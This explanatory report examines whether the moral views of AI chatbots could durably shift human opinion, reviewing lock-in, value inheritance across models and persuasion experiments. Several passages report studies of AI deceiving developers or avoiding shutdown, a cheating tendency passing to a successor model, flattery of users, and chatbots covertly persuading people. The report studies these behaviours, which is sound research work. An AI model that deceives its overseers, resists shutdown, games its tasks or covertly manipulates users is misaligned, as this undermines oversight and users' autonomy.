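# Can the moral views of near-term AI systems shape the long-run future by changing human opinion?

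## The argument, the counter-argument and the terms they use

People bring moral questions, such as whether the suffering of fish matters, to artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. Ten friends would probably give several different opinions, but a chatbot tends to give everyone who asks the same answer in substance, even if the wording varies. Its developer can also change all of those answers at once by training it differently. If the answers change what people think, they could move moral opinion in many places in the same direction. Whether such a change could last long enough to affect the distant future is a question in longtermism, the branch of ethics concerned with the very long-run effects of present actions.

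Nautilus' *AI's Innate Bias Against Animals* (2025) describes an informal test of the fish case. The writers asked several chatbots to analyse the ethics of a sentence about a farmer who poisons his neighbour's fish farm. In October 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 usually discussed the harm to the neighbour and left out the fish. In November 2025 ChatGPT included the suffering and death of the fish among the issues. When asked repeatedly for the world's ten most pressing ethical issues, GPT-5.1 listed animal welfare or cruelty in six runs out of ten, but never in the top three.

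The answer changed within about two years. That alone does not prove that a different outcome was possible, since every company's models might have drifted the same way whatever anyone chose. Differences between models are more direct evidence. CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning), a group that builds tests of how AI systems treat animals, found that adding one sentence of guidance about welfare raised Claude models' scores by 47 to 49 percentage points, but those of GPT-4.1 and Gemini by only 4 to 6.

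### The argument in five premises

A moral view is a belief or attitude about what is right, wrong or valuable, or about what is owed to whom. The moral views an AI system expresses are part of its character, meaning the stable dispositions it shows in ethically significant situations. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, also count the software around the trained model, such as a developer's standing instructions and the filters on its output. Developers describe the character they want in a model specification, a published document on how their AI should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which the company writes that it wants Claude "to have good values". This report is concerned with the words that users read, so nothing below depends on whether an AI system really believes anything.

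The argument for a lasting effect runs as follows.

1. AI systems express moral views, and those views could have been different.
2. These expressed views change the moral views of users.
3. The changes spread from users to the wider society.
4. The changes last until some event fixes society's course.
5. From then on, they affect the long-run future.

The second premise is easiest to believe where people have not made up their minds. MacAskill and Davidson give the example of someone who asks an AI whom to vote for. This person may have weak opinions and little idea of how to think the question through, and would accept many different kinds of reply. MacAskill and Davidson expect AI systems to influence users' ethical views and their reflection, the process of revising moral views through argument, evidence and experience. They also expect an indirect effect, as people influenced by their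 own AI systems go on to influence others.

Only the counterfactual share of the change in opinion counts as the chatbots' effect, meaning the part that would not have happened without them. If concern for fish would have grown anyway, because of documentaries or new research on pain, that growth is not part of the share.

How demanding the fourth premise is depends on how fast a shift in opinion fades and how long it is until the event that fixes the long-run outcome. A shift's half-life is the time it takes to fade to half its original size. If the rate of fading is steady, about a thousandth of the shift remains after ten years when the half-life is one year, and about 70 per cent remains when it is twenty years. Most writers on the subject have in mind an event connected with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that humans can, because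 AGI may give powerful people the means to preserve their values indefinitely.

### The counter-argument

A sceptic can accept that moral opinion will keep changing, perhaps beyond recognition, and that chatbots may be among the causes. But the sceptic claims that it will change towards an endpoint that does not depend on chatbots.

Four things might determine such an endpoint. The first is human nature, if people in all periods share the same deep values and differ only on the surface. The forum post *Partial value takeover without world takeover* raises this as an arguable possibility, with moustaches, opera and family size as examples of what varies. The second is economic conditions. For example, the invention of agriculture probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, regardless of what anyone had preached beforehand. The third is competition, if groups with certain values outgrow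 or defeat the rest. The fourth is good reasoning, if people who think carefully for long enough end up agreeing.

On this account, calling future views "fixed" means only that early influence doesn't change where they end up. They could still be completely different from today's views. Suppose that in every likely history people come to give fish full moral consideration, by 2100 in some histories and by 2300 in others. A chatbot could bring that change forward by two centuries, but attitudes to fish in the year 10,000 would be the same in all of them.

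The sceptic therefore has no need to dispute the first three premises. An experiment in which chatbots persuade thousands of people, and in which the effect spreads to their friends, would leave this objection standing, because the objection is aimed at the fourth and fifth premises. (There is a separate objection to the first premise, namely that market competition and users' instructions leave developers little choice about AI character.)

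### Valleys, bowls and lasting effects

Convergence is the tendency of people or societies with different starting views to end with roughly the same ones. Views that converge are like a ball in a single bowl. A push changes the ball's route, and perhaps how long it takes to settle, but it still comes to rest at the bottom. Without convergence, views could instead behave like a ball on a ridge above several valleys. A light push at the start can decide which valley the ball ends in, and an equally light push will not get it out.

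The landscape with valleys illustrates path dependence, in which a later outcome depends on earlier events that could easily have gone differently. The bowl illustrates washing out, in which an action's effects fade until the long-run outcome is what it would have been without the action.

*Partial value takeover without world takeover* suggests that taking over 1 per cent of the world might yield about 1 per cent of the future in expectation, since a small faction may later lose everything but may also end up with everything. This is reasonable in the picture of a ball on flat ground, where later knocks are equally likely to push the ball either way. But if the ball is in a bowl, it rolls back to the bottom, and the faction's initial 1 per cent gives it no share of the long-run future.

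Influence can also wash out without any convergence, because values never stop changing. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) separate these possibilities. On two of the views they list, evolutionary pressure or moral reflection drives intelligent life to a particular end, so the outcome is in effect already settled. On another, nobody will ever be able to predict what intelligent beings will choose over the following thousand years. They argue instead that civilisation could become stable in many different forms, with early events determining which. They claim only that such stability is feasible, and they allow that most humans might reach fairly similar ideas of the good after enough thought.

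William MacAskill sets out what a reply to the sceptic would have to establish in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. An effect must meet three conditions:

- It is path-dependent: it could easily have failed to occur if history had gone another way.
- It is extremely persistent: in expectation it lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, assuming that lifetime is long.
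- It predictably influences the expected value of the future, even the very distant future.

Persistent path dependence means that all three conditions hold. MacAskill uses a roulette wheel to show that a wild past does not imply a wild future, since the ball always settles into a slot. But someone who jogs the table while the wheel spins may well change the slot permanently, with no idea whether the new number is better. Jogging the table then meets the first two conditions and fails the third. A chatbot's influence on moral opinion could fail in the same way if it had a large effect in a direction nobody could have foreseen.

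MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI systems disempowering humanity. He also points out a difficulty for the view that preventing extinction is the only way to have a lasting influence on the future. An AI that seized control would probably build its own civilisation. Anyone who thinks this would be a long-run disaster must believe that some kinds of future civilisation are worse than others and that events this century can determine which kind comes about.

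### Lock-in

Writers often call the event in the fourth premise lock-in, but not all of them mean the same thing by it. Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century lock-in* uses the word for a state in which key facts about society, such as who holds power or which ideologies dominate, stay fixed indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) uses it for a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change.

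Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid Ord's version because it requires deciding who is able to make the change, which is hard to decide for beings designed to dislike that change. MacAskill has a related worry that rulers may be able to alter their society but never do so.

*AGI and Lock-in* instead defines a feature of the world as becoming locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and is much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a non-trivial probability. In global value lock-in, the feature is the values of powerful actors. Many sets of values might have prevailed before the event, but afterwards all powerful actors hold values from a much narrower range and are very unlikely to leave it.

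Under this definition, a locked-in society may keep changing. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant world power after the creation of superintelligent AI. The winner's system of government might change many times, but the contest could still have narrowed what eventually happens. The definition has two weaknesses, which its authors acknowledge. It does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze one group's current opinions from the settled judgement of a society that has thought for centuries and remains open to argument. It also has no sharp threshold, because "notable" uncertainty is a matter of degree, so MacAskill treats lock-in as a large amount of predictable path dependence.

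Lock-in could stop moral views before they converge, like a ball stopped before it reaches the bottom of the bowl. If careful reflection would bring everyone to the same view of fish after five hundred years, but some group fixes its values after fifty, the outcome depends on how far opinion has moved by then. Anyone who expects convergence must therefore also believe that it will come before lock-in, or that whoever fixes society's course will leave room for it to continue.

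### Where the debate came from

The idea predates chatbots. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, distinguished actions that speed up the world's development from those that alter its course, which he called trajectory changes. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so in the long run his work mainly made electric light arrive sooner. The US Constitution, by contrast, could easily have been different, and it has been hard to amend. Beckstead suggested that teaching the next generation slightly better moral values might create "a small, persistent change in the far future".

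He also treated values differently from most problems because people whose values have changed may not agree that there is a problem. A society that has stopped caring about fish, for example, will not try to correct that mistake. Future people can usually solve other problems for themselves, which is a good reason not to worry too much on their behalf.

Beckstead was doubtful about planning specific changes of this kind. He wrote that no one could have predicted the lasting effects of the life of Jesus, and he favoured indirect methods such as better education and the spread of humanitarian values. Campaigners have since applied similar thinking to AI. In *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare*, Anima International announces a team to work on this, arguing that the values in today's AI systems could end up affecting trillions of animals.

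Anima International's main concern is with decisions that AI systems will make themselves, for instance in managing food production. Much of MacAskill and Davidson's case for working on AI character also concerns what AI systems will do, such as whether they would help with a coup or how they would advise a head of state. Influence on users' ethical views is one of the other considerations they list. An AI system's own actions might greatly affect the distant future even if its influence on human opinion hardly does, or the reverse.

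### How the premises combine

All five premises must be true for the conclusion to follow, so their probabilities multiply. Give each premise a probability of 0.8, on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and the whole argument has a probability of about 0.33. Lower a single premise to 0.05 and the figure drops to 0.02, however good the evidence for the other four. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

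The premises also come in degrees, and here a formula from MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, is useful. They write the change in value that an event brings about, through some feature of the world, as a product:

change in value = significance × persistence × contingency

Persistence is how long the feature lasts, given the event. Contingency is the fraction of that duration that is due to the event. Significance is the average value per unit of time over the extra duration. If any factor is close to zero, the product is also close to zero, unless another factor is large enough to compensate.

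If the feature is widespread concern for fish, which lasts a million years, and chatbots merely bring it forward by 50 years, its contingency is 50 divided by 1,000,000, or 0.00005. If instead the concern might never arise, and chatbots raise the chance of its lasting a million years from 50 to 51 per cent, the expected gain is 10,000 years, two hundred times as much. The example puts numbers on Beckstead's distinction between the light bulb and the Constitution. It also shows that the size of chatbots' long-run effect depends heavily on whether moral opinion can settle on only one view or on several.

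MacAskill and colleagues also warn that, under uncertainty, the average of a product usually differs from the product of the averages. Suppose that a rapid arrival of AGI would make AI systems very influential and also make opinions permanent. Both factors would then be high in the same futures, so estimating each separately and multiplying the results would give too low a figure. The figure could equally be too high, if the opinions that a chatbot shifts most easily are also the ones that the next conversation shifts back.

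## Where an AI's moral views come from and whether later systems inherit them

The argument's first premise is that AI systems express moral views which could have been different. Whether that is true depends on what determines those views and how much choice a developer has. How long the views last depends partly on whether new models inherit them, because the leading companies now replace their models every few months. Chatbots will keep repeating an inherited view long after the original system is gone, but a view that new models don't inherit can last only in the people who heard it.

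### From training text to a reply

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers first train the model to do this on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. The text includes many arguments about right and wrong and a great deal about how AI systems behave or might behave, though nobody sets out to teach ethics at this stage.

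Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such descriptions affect a model's own choices. They trained several versions of a small model from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They then gave each version 4,174 questions in which an AI had to choose between two actions, one of them bad, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. For most of the questions, they had generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and film plots, about an AI in a similar situation. On those questions, the version trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time. When documents about well-behaved AIs made up about 1 per cent of the training text, the rate was 9 per cent. On the remaining questions, which had no matching documents, the rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent. The questions are about power and deception rather than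 fish, but the results show that a model can acquire a disposition from descriptions alone.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on example conversations so that it answers questions as an assistant would. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' answers to 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion during this training. When they fine-tuned a Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of the training. The same model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of machine-written exercises, became 15 points more supportive of immigration but hardly any more neutral. The people who compiled these collections wanted models to follow instructions and had no particular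 aim regarding immigration.

Developers then show the model pairs of answers and train it towards the better one. In Bhatia and colleagues' tests, this preference training usually changed the model's views much less, because the better and worse answers in the standard datasets differ mainly in style. One method, however, raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 percentage points. When the researchers wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides, one common method moved the model's stance, though more easily in a direction it already leaned.

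Developers use the model specification in these later stages, when they write or grade the examples according to its principles. No specification covers every case. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight et al., 2025) describes a question about charging different prices in regions with different incomes. One OpenAI model stressed social equity in its answer and another stressed the market. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, both should have taken an objective point of view and had no agenda, but it is hard to see what an objective answer would be. When the specification doesn't settle a question, the model's answer presumably depends on the example conversations and the pretraining text.

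After training, the developer or a business that builds on the model can add a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions that the user doesn't normally see. MacAskill and Davidson imagine "JosephAI", a general-purpose model with a system prompt to help Mormons keep their faith. In one version, it never questions their beliefs and helps them cut off friends who disagree. In another, it helps them live by Mormon teachings but keeps mentioning other worldviews. The business might write the same prompt for both, and the difference would come from the character the developer trained. In CaML's test, one sentence of welfare guidance moved Claude models far more than Gemini or GPT-4.1, which also suggests that the same instruction affects models differently.

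Finally, what a user says in conversation can change a model's answers, even without explicit instructions. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position on a question, had them debate it with another model for ten rounds, and asked again. The questions were a mix of moral dilemmas and requests that raise safety concerns. GPT-5's stated position shifted in 54.7 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 24.9 per cent. GPT-5's figure rose to 72.7 per cent when the other model tried to persuade it with factual information. Reading long political texts had smaller effects, shifting models' positions on political questions in between 7 and 27 per cent of cases, with Grok 4 at the top of the range.

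These debates were between models, and the researchers chose safety requests on which models disagree, so the rates in ordinary conversations are probably lower. The models also date from 2025, and their successors may change position less easily. The result still matters for the second premise, because someone who argues with a chatbot at length may persuade it to adopt their own opinion and then hear that opinion repeated back. Training influences the answer most when a person asks an open question and reveals little about their own view. Such a shift does not alter the model itself, so it lasts only as long as the conversation, although products that remember earlier conversations may carry some of it over.

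### How far models differ

Zhang and colleagues gave more than 300,000 questions to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each question forced a choice between two respectable values. In one, a user wanted an exciting story about two 14-year-old shoplifters, with no moral lesson. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 6 according to how strongly it favoured each value. On over 220,000 questions, at least one pair of models disagreed significantly, and on more than 70,000, most of the models diverged substantially. Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility, Gemini models to prioritise emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok to prioritise efficiency. Responses on social equity and justice showed no such clear pattern by company.

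These figures do not measure how often chatbots disagree in everyday use. The researchers designed the questions to provoke disagreement and rewrote many of them so that the user already leaned strongly one way. They also used a Claude model to score the answers.

*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) gives a different impression. It reports how ten models from nine companies, including five that Zhang's group did not test, chose between pairs of acts. Each act fell under one of five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. The acts received Elo ratings, like chess players, based on how often a model chose them. Acts connected with authority had the highest average rating in eight of the ten models, and those connected with sanctity had the lowest in all ten. For each concern, the average ratings from any two models differed by at most 23 points. On the usual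 Elo scale, a 23-point gap gives the higher-rated player about a 53 per cent chance of winning.

The two results are compatible, because an average over many acts can hide disagreement about particular ones, and Zhang's group was looking for such disagreement. Leading models seem to share broad moral priorities but disagree when respectable values conflict.

Similarity between models strengthens the argument in one way and weakens it in others. If every chatbot favours the same view, their combined effect on opinion is greater, because users who switch between them get the same answer. But then no single developer's choice makes much difference. And if the similarity comes from shared web text or commercial pressure, it may have been hard to avoid, which would make the effect less contingent.

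### How much freedom developers have

MacAskill and Davidson raise the main objection to their own case, that developers have little real choice about an AI's character. Companies need profits, satisfied users and public approval, and governments want economic and military power. Competition for these things might lead every company to build much the same AI, one that is as helpful as possible, seldom refuses requests in some settings such as military ones, and is perhaps inclined to flatter. Or companies might let customers pick the character they like, in which case characters would vary greatly but developers would not be choosing them.

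Human instruction is the other constraint. A determined user can ignore the AI's advice, change its system prompt, divide the task into harmless-looking parts or retrain the model. MacAskill and Davidson give the example of an AI company deciding how to split its computing power between safety research and making its models more capable. An AI adviser might influence that decision slightly, but market forces and the priorities of the company's leaders will matter far more. They add in a footnote that some characters may be hard to train, because the pretraining text already steers models towards a few types.

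Flattery is probably the most serious of these possibilities for moral opinion, because a chatbot that agrees with whatever each user already thinks can't spread a moral view of its own. William MacAskill said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that companies might remove only the worst excesses and leave chatbots that still subtly reinforce people's political and ethical views. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought flattery could persist because people enjoy it. But Wiblin also said he had stopped using Gemini because of it, so flattery evidently loses some customers too.

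MacAskill and Davidson reply that the constraints are loose. Companies with very different cultures succeed in the same market, and Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ in meaningful ways. Only a handful of companies will probably lead in powerful AI, and there might be just one at the crucial time. If progress is very fast, the market may not have time to eliminate choices that reduce profits only slightly. Users often have no fixed idea of what they want, which also leaves companies room to choose.

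The measurements by Zhang and colleagues support this reply as a description of 2025, when four rival companies were selling models with different priorities. It is weaker as a prediction, because MacAskill and Davidson themselves expect the leading companies to copy whatever seems to work from each other. It is also more convincing for some moral questions than for others. MacAskill and Davidson note that the public cares intensely about child sexual abuse material and hardly at all about AI systems' answers on metaethics, the study of what morality is. The suffering of fish is probably closer to metaethics. A company whose chatbot mentions it is unlikely to lose many customers, whereas a company whose chatbot took a firm side on abortion might lose a lot. MacAskill agreed with Wiblin that even in the leading companies only a few people have primary responsibility for the models' personality.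 Where developers do have latitude, this makes it easier to believe that those few people could have chosen differently.

Some changes to an AI's character might also do a lot of good at almost no commercial cost. MacAskill and Davidson think this is especially likely for rare events such as constitutional crises, which happen too seldom for the market to shape how an AI behaves in them. They also suggest that users might be mildly annoyed when an AI encourages them to reflect on their values, but not enough to switch to a competitor. This second example is more relevant here, because any effect on moral opinion would come from huge numbers of ordinary conversations.

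It is uncertain how much users would be annoyed by an AI that tried to influence their morals. Wiblin said that many people would find it creepy for an AI to weigh their requests against an agenda of making them better people. MacAskill proposes only that an AI should help someone think through an ethical dilemma, without telling them that Kant was right. So the changes that would annoy users least are mostly changes in how chatbots help people to reflect. Promoting a specific moral conclusion might annoy them more.

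The reply most relevant to lasting influence is that competition could settle in several different ways. MacAskill and Davidson suggest that the public might expect AI systems to have ethical commitments and be horrified when one helps with something unethical, or might regard AI as a mere tool. Companies would build AI to fit whichever expectation had taken hold, and regulation might reinforce it. The first AI systems people encounter could determine which expectation takes hold. MacAskill and Davidson cite large changes in attitudes to nuclear power, the insecticide DDT and facial recognition as evidence that opinion on such matters is malleable.

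The claim requires expectations to be easy to shape at first and hard to shift later. Those examples support only the first part, because attitudes to nuclear power and DDT changed after people had lived with both for years. Some evidence suggests that users' expectations of AI harden quickly. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model on releasing GPT-5, many users protested. MacAskill read through their complaints and concluded that they missed the model's friendship more than its flattery. But attachment to a model's friendly manner is not attachment to its moral views, and a company could change the views while keeping the manner.

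The last of the four replies is that people in power will make demands about the character of AI systems once those systems are capable of overthrowing a government or helping to do so. The United States government will not accept an AI that would ever try to overthrow it, and China's leaders will not want foreign armies to use AI systems that would help to overthrow them. Such demands will probably be made in haste. MacAskill and Davidson propose working out in advance what a broad coalition of powerful groups would accept, so that the change goes more smoothly.

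This is a reason to work on AI character now, but it does little to answer the objection, because it assumes that outside demands will constrain developers more in future. It leaves open how many subjects those demands will cover. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, cite a finding that Chinese models tend to take American centre-left positions except on topics that the state censors. If that is typical, governments will dictate models' answers on the subjects they care about, and training text will continue to shape the other answers.

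### Four kinds of inertia

The two best-known specifications are provisional. OpenAI writes that its Model Spec applies "0-3 months ahead of the present", and Anthropic expects to change Claude's constitution in important ways. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* (2026) nevertheless argues that four kinds of inertia will make the behaviour of present models strongly influence that of later, more powerful ones.

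Later systems can inherit moral views most directly through training data. Developers often have an existing model solve problems, keep its successful answers and reasoning, and train the next model on them. They select this material for correct solutions, not for values, but Forethought argues that values can be passed on anyway. It cites an experiment in which researchers told a model to look for ways of cheating on its tasks, then kept only the reasoning from attempts in which it had not cheated. A second model trained on that reasoning still developed a tendency to cheat. The suggested explanation is that training a model to give certain answers also teaches it to be the kind of character that would give them.

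Text on the web could have a similar effect. Tice and colleagues found that descriptions of AI in general influence a model, so what people write about Claude or ChatGPT by name might too.

The WildChat result is an example of models inheriting a moral stance. Bhatia and colleagues think their models became neutral on contested subjects because GPT-3.5, whose answers they learned from, tended to be neutral. The models came from Meta and Alibaba, which had no part in deciding how GPT-3.5 should answer. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that the source of the training text matters even when its subject is fixed. They had three models generate documents on animal welfare from identical templates. A model trained on Gemini's documents scored 46.7 per cent on a test of concern for animals, compared with 37.3 per cent for Grok's documents and 38.4 per cent for Claude's. The difference may reflect the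 quality of the documents more than the values of the model that wrote them, and there was only one training run for each set.

Forethought concedes that when a behaviour is narrow and easy to notice, a developer can probably overcome direct inertia by training on examples of the opposite behaviour. Abstract attitudes could be much harder to change. For example, whether a chatbot mentions fish is narrow, and ChatGPT's answer to the fish-farm question did change between 2023 and 2025. A general tendency to treat animals as less important than people would be harder to spot and remove.

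Forethought also expects companies to make small revisions to a specification rather than start afresh. A specification represents agreement between lawyers, engineers, managers and outside advisers, who would be reluctant to negotiate it all again. The company has adapted its training methods to it and seen how it performs over billions of conversations, while any large change brings unknown risks. The people who wrote it may also be proud of it.

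This matters most in a scenario where AI systems do the research that produces their successors, and a model's intelligence doubles every week for two or three months. The humans in charge would be under great pressure and might keep the existing specification as a safe default without really deciding to. Forethought acknowledges that people dispute how likely such a rapid increase is, and whether the resulting system would keep any recognisable character. AI systems might also make it easy to rewrite the specification along the way. But they may be better at tasks with a clear measure of success than at improving an ethical document, and people who suspected an AI of bad goals would probably not let it edit its own rules.

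Even if a specification survived all this, it would preserve only what it contains. Zhang and colleagues found widely differing answers that all complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, so two generations of models could follow the same document and still give different moral advice. Institutional habit therefore passes on general principles, such as honesty, more reliably than specific opinions, such as one about fish.

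Users and software developers are a third source of inertia. People dislike changes in products they rely on, and many would object if a chatbot began to refuse more requests or fewer. Businesses also write software that relies on a model's existing behaviour. If current models refuse to help with obviously harmful acts, a business may not build its own filter, and would have to add one before moving to a model that did not refuse. Forethought compares this with technical standards such as the status codes that web servers send, which have lasted because so much else depends on them. This inertia applies only to existing uses of AI, however, and the most important uses may not have begun. Little software seems to depend on a chatbot's opinion about a moral question such as fishing.

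Public norms are the fourth kind. If everyone knows that the leading chatbots are impartial about the current government and the companies that made them, a government that demanded a partisan chatbot would be visibly breaking a standard, and voters might punish it. Without the precedent, the same demand might pass unnoticed. Forethought expects this effect to protect mainly standards that the public thinks are good, and regards its overall strength as undetermined. The effect would grow if regulators made current practice the rule, and weaken if many more organisations could train leading models.

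Impartiality is one of the things that norms are most likely to preserve, and it would reduce chatbots' influence on the subjects it covered. A chatbot that presents both sides of the abortion debate for fifty years is not pushing opinion in either direction, though it may still affect how people reason. Inertia therefore does not guarantee that today's systems will have a lasting effect on particular moral opinions. Forethought also treats inertia as something companies can resist, and advises them to prepare alternative specifications and training data so that they can change important behaviours quickly.

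### Whether instilled values survive further training

A later system can directly inherit a value only if that value survives any training that comes after it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh of CaML tested this with concern for animals. They used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. They trained one copy on roughly 2,500 documents in the style of institutional reports, which contained no moral commands but in which attention to animals' welfare accompanied better results. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions and answers in which an AI replied compassionately about animals.

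Both copies then went through ordinary instruction training unrelated to animals. At each stage the researchers tested them on ANIMA, a set of 26 questions on subjects such as farming, urban planning and encounters with unfamiliar species. Another model scored the answers on up to 13 criteria, such as whether they considered how many animals would suffer. The average scores were as follows.

| Unrelated training afterwards | Copy trained on documents | Copy trained on questions and answers |
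|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' advantage shrank from 36 points to 6, and then to half a point, which was not statistically significant. Brazilek and Tidmarsh conclude that values instilled this way may need explicit protection to last through normal training.

Both copies had learned to care about animals, so the final row shows only that documents no longer worked better than questions and answers. The first copy's fall from 76.8 to about 50 per cent is better evidence that the concern faded. Some of the gap also closed because the second copy improved by 10 points during the last round of unrelated training, which the researchers suspect has to do with the format of the data. But in a separate test, training on animal documents made the model more compassionate towards humans, whom the documents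 never mentioned, and this difference remained after instruction training.

Tice and colleagues found much greater persistence. They put all their models through the same later training, using more than two million conversations, and then tested them with a system prompt telling them to be helpful, harmless and honest. The version whose early training included documents about well-behaved AIs picked the bad action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the version trained on ordinary text. The version whose early training included documents about badly behaved AIs also ended up behaving better than the ordinary one, perhaps because the early exposure made bad behaviour easier to train away. A developer could not have reliably predicted that improvement.

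One possible reason for the conflict, suggested by Brazilek and Tidmarsh, is the order of training. They added their documents to a model that had already learned to be an assistant, whereas the other group included theirs from the start. Another is the amount of data, since the animal documents came to about 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), roughly a thousandth of what the other group used. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the wider evidence on persistence as mixed, with some values lasting through later training and others weakening when a model is actively pressured to abandon them.

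The type of later training also seems to matter. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiments, fine-tuning on example conversations greatly reduced concern for animals, but training with a reward for good answers did not. Bhatia and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning sets most of a model's views and that preference training usually doesn't change them. A company that wanted concern for animals to last could therefore include suitable examples in the fine-tuning of every new model, at little expense. But it would have to keep choosing to do so, and later managers who were indifferent might let the concern disappear without noticing.

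## How conversations with AI change individuals' moral views

A moral view can pass from one model to the next without affecting people, so the argument needs a second premise, that the views chatbots express change the views of their users. More than 80,000 people have taken part in relevant experiments, but nearly all of them discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Only a few experiments looked at moral judgments specifically, and even fewer followed up with participants later.

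### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

The most direct evidence comes from Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They recruited 53 people with an average age of 23 through the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short scenarios in which somebody behaves badly. In one, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance, and in another, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. Participants rated how immoral the act was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely), and how much punishment it deserved. They then talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the same scenario again.

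For four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the act with the participant and had hidden instructions to change their rating. If the participant had rated the act above 5, the chatbot encouraged leniency by asking, for example, about the wrongdoer's motives or whether the harm could be undone. If the rating was below 5, it encouraged strictness by asking about foreseeable harm and neglected duties. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. For the other four scenarios, a control chatbot made friendly conversation about neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

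Of the 53 participants, 47 rated the scenarios a third time, 14 to 16 days later. Where the chatbot had argued for leniency, their average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and was 6.81 two weeks later. Where it had argued for strictness, which it did with only 26 of them, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and was 4.67 two weeks later. In the control condition, the average went from 5.58 to 5.55 and then to 5.38. Views on punishment changed much less consistently.

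Teng and colleagues also report the results as Cohen's *d*, which divides a change by the spread of the scores. Their values run from 0.74 to 1.58 immediately afterwards and from 1.04 to just over 2 at follow-up, where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. These figures make the shift towards leniency look bigger than it was. The shift was only half a point on a nine-point scale, but the starting scores were all above 5 by design, which limited their spread and so raised *d*.

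The paper reports that participants did not notice the attempt to persuade them. Its evidence is that they rated the persuasive and control chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, because a person can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still like it. Asking participants directly what the chatbot had been trying to do would have been a better test.

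A more serious problem is that the chatbot almost always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. High ratings tend to fall and low ratings to rise when people answer a second time, and thinking about a scenario for five minutes might moderate an extreme judgment whatever the chatbot argued. The control conversations were about cats, so they don't control for the effect of thinking about the scenario. Teng and colleagues did check for the effect of answering twice, by looking only at scenarios that people had initially rated above 5. Immediately after the conversation, ratings had fallen only where the chatbot had argued for leniency. Over the next two weeks, ratings in the leniency condition held steady, while the control ratings fell significantly. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between the two conditions narrowed,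 which contradicts their claim that the effect grew stronger.

Participants gave their follow-up ratings through an emailed link, with no chatbot present, so the shift was probably not just a passing mood or politeness towards the machine. But two weeks is too short to estimate the shift's half-life. After two weeks, a shift with a half-life of one month would still have about 72 per cent of its original size, and one with a half-life of ten years would have over 99 per cent. An experiment with 47 people can't reliably distinguish between these, although the first shift would be gone within a year or so and the second might outlast several generations of AI models.

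### Larger experiments on politics

The political experiments are much bigger and have better controls. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models. The researchers chose the position and told the model to argue for it. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. They moved 9.4 points further towards the model's position than people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they initially disagreed.

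People's choice between candidates seems harder to influence. In a *Nature* study by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), more than 2,300 Americans spent about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, people who talked to a chatbot for the candidate they opposed moved roughly two to four points towards that candidate. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, notes that the effect reached double digits in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure. Voters presumably had firmer opinions of Trump than of the measure.

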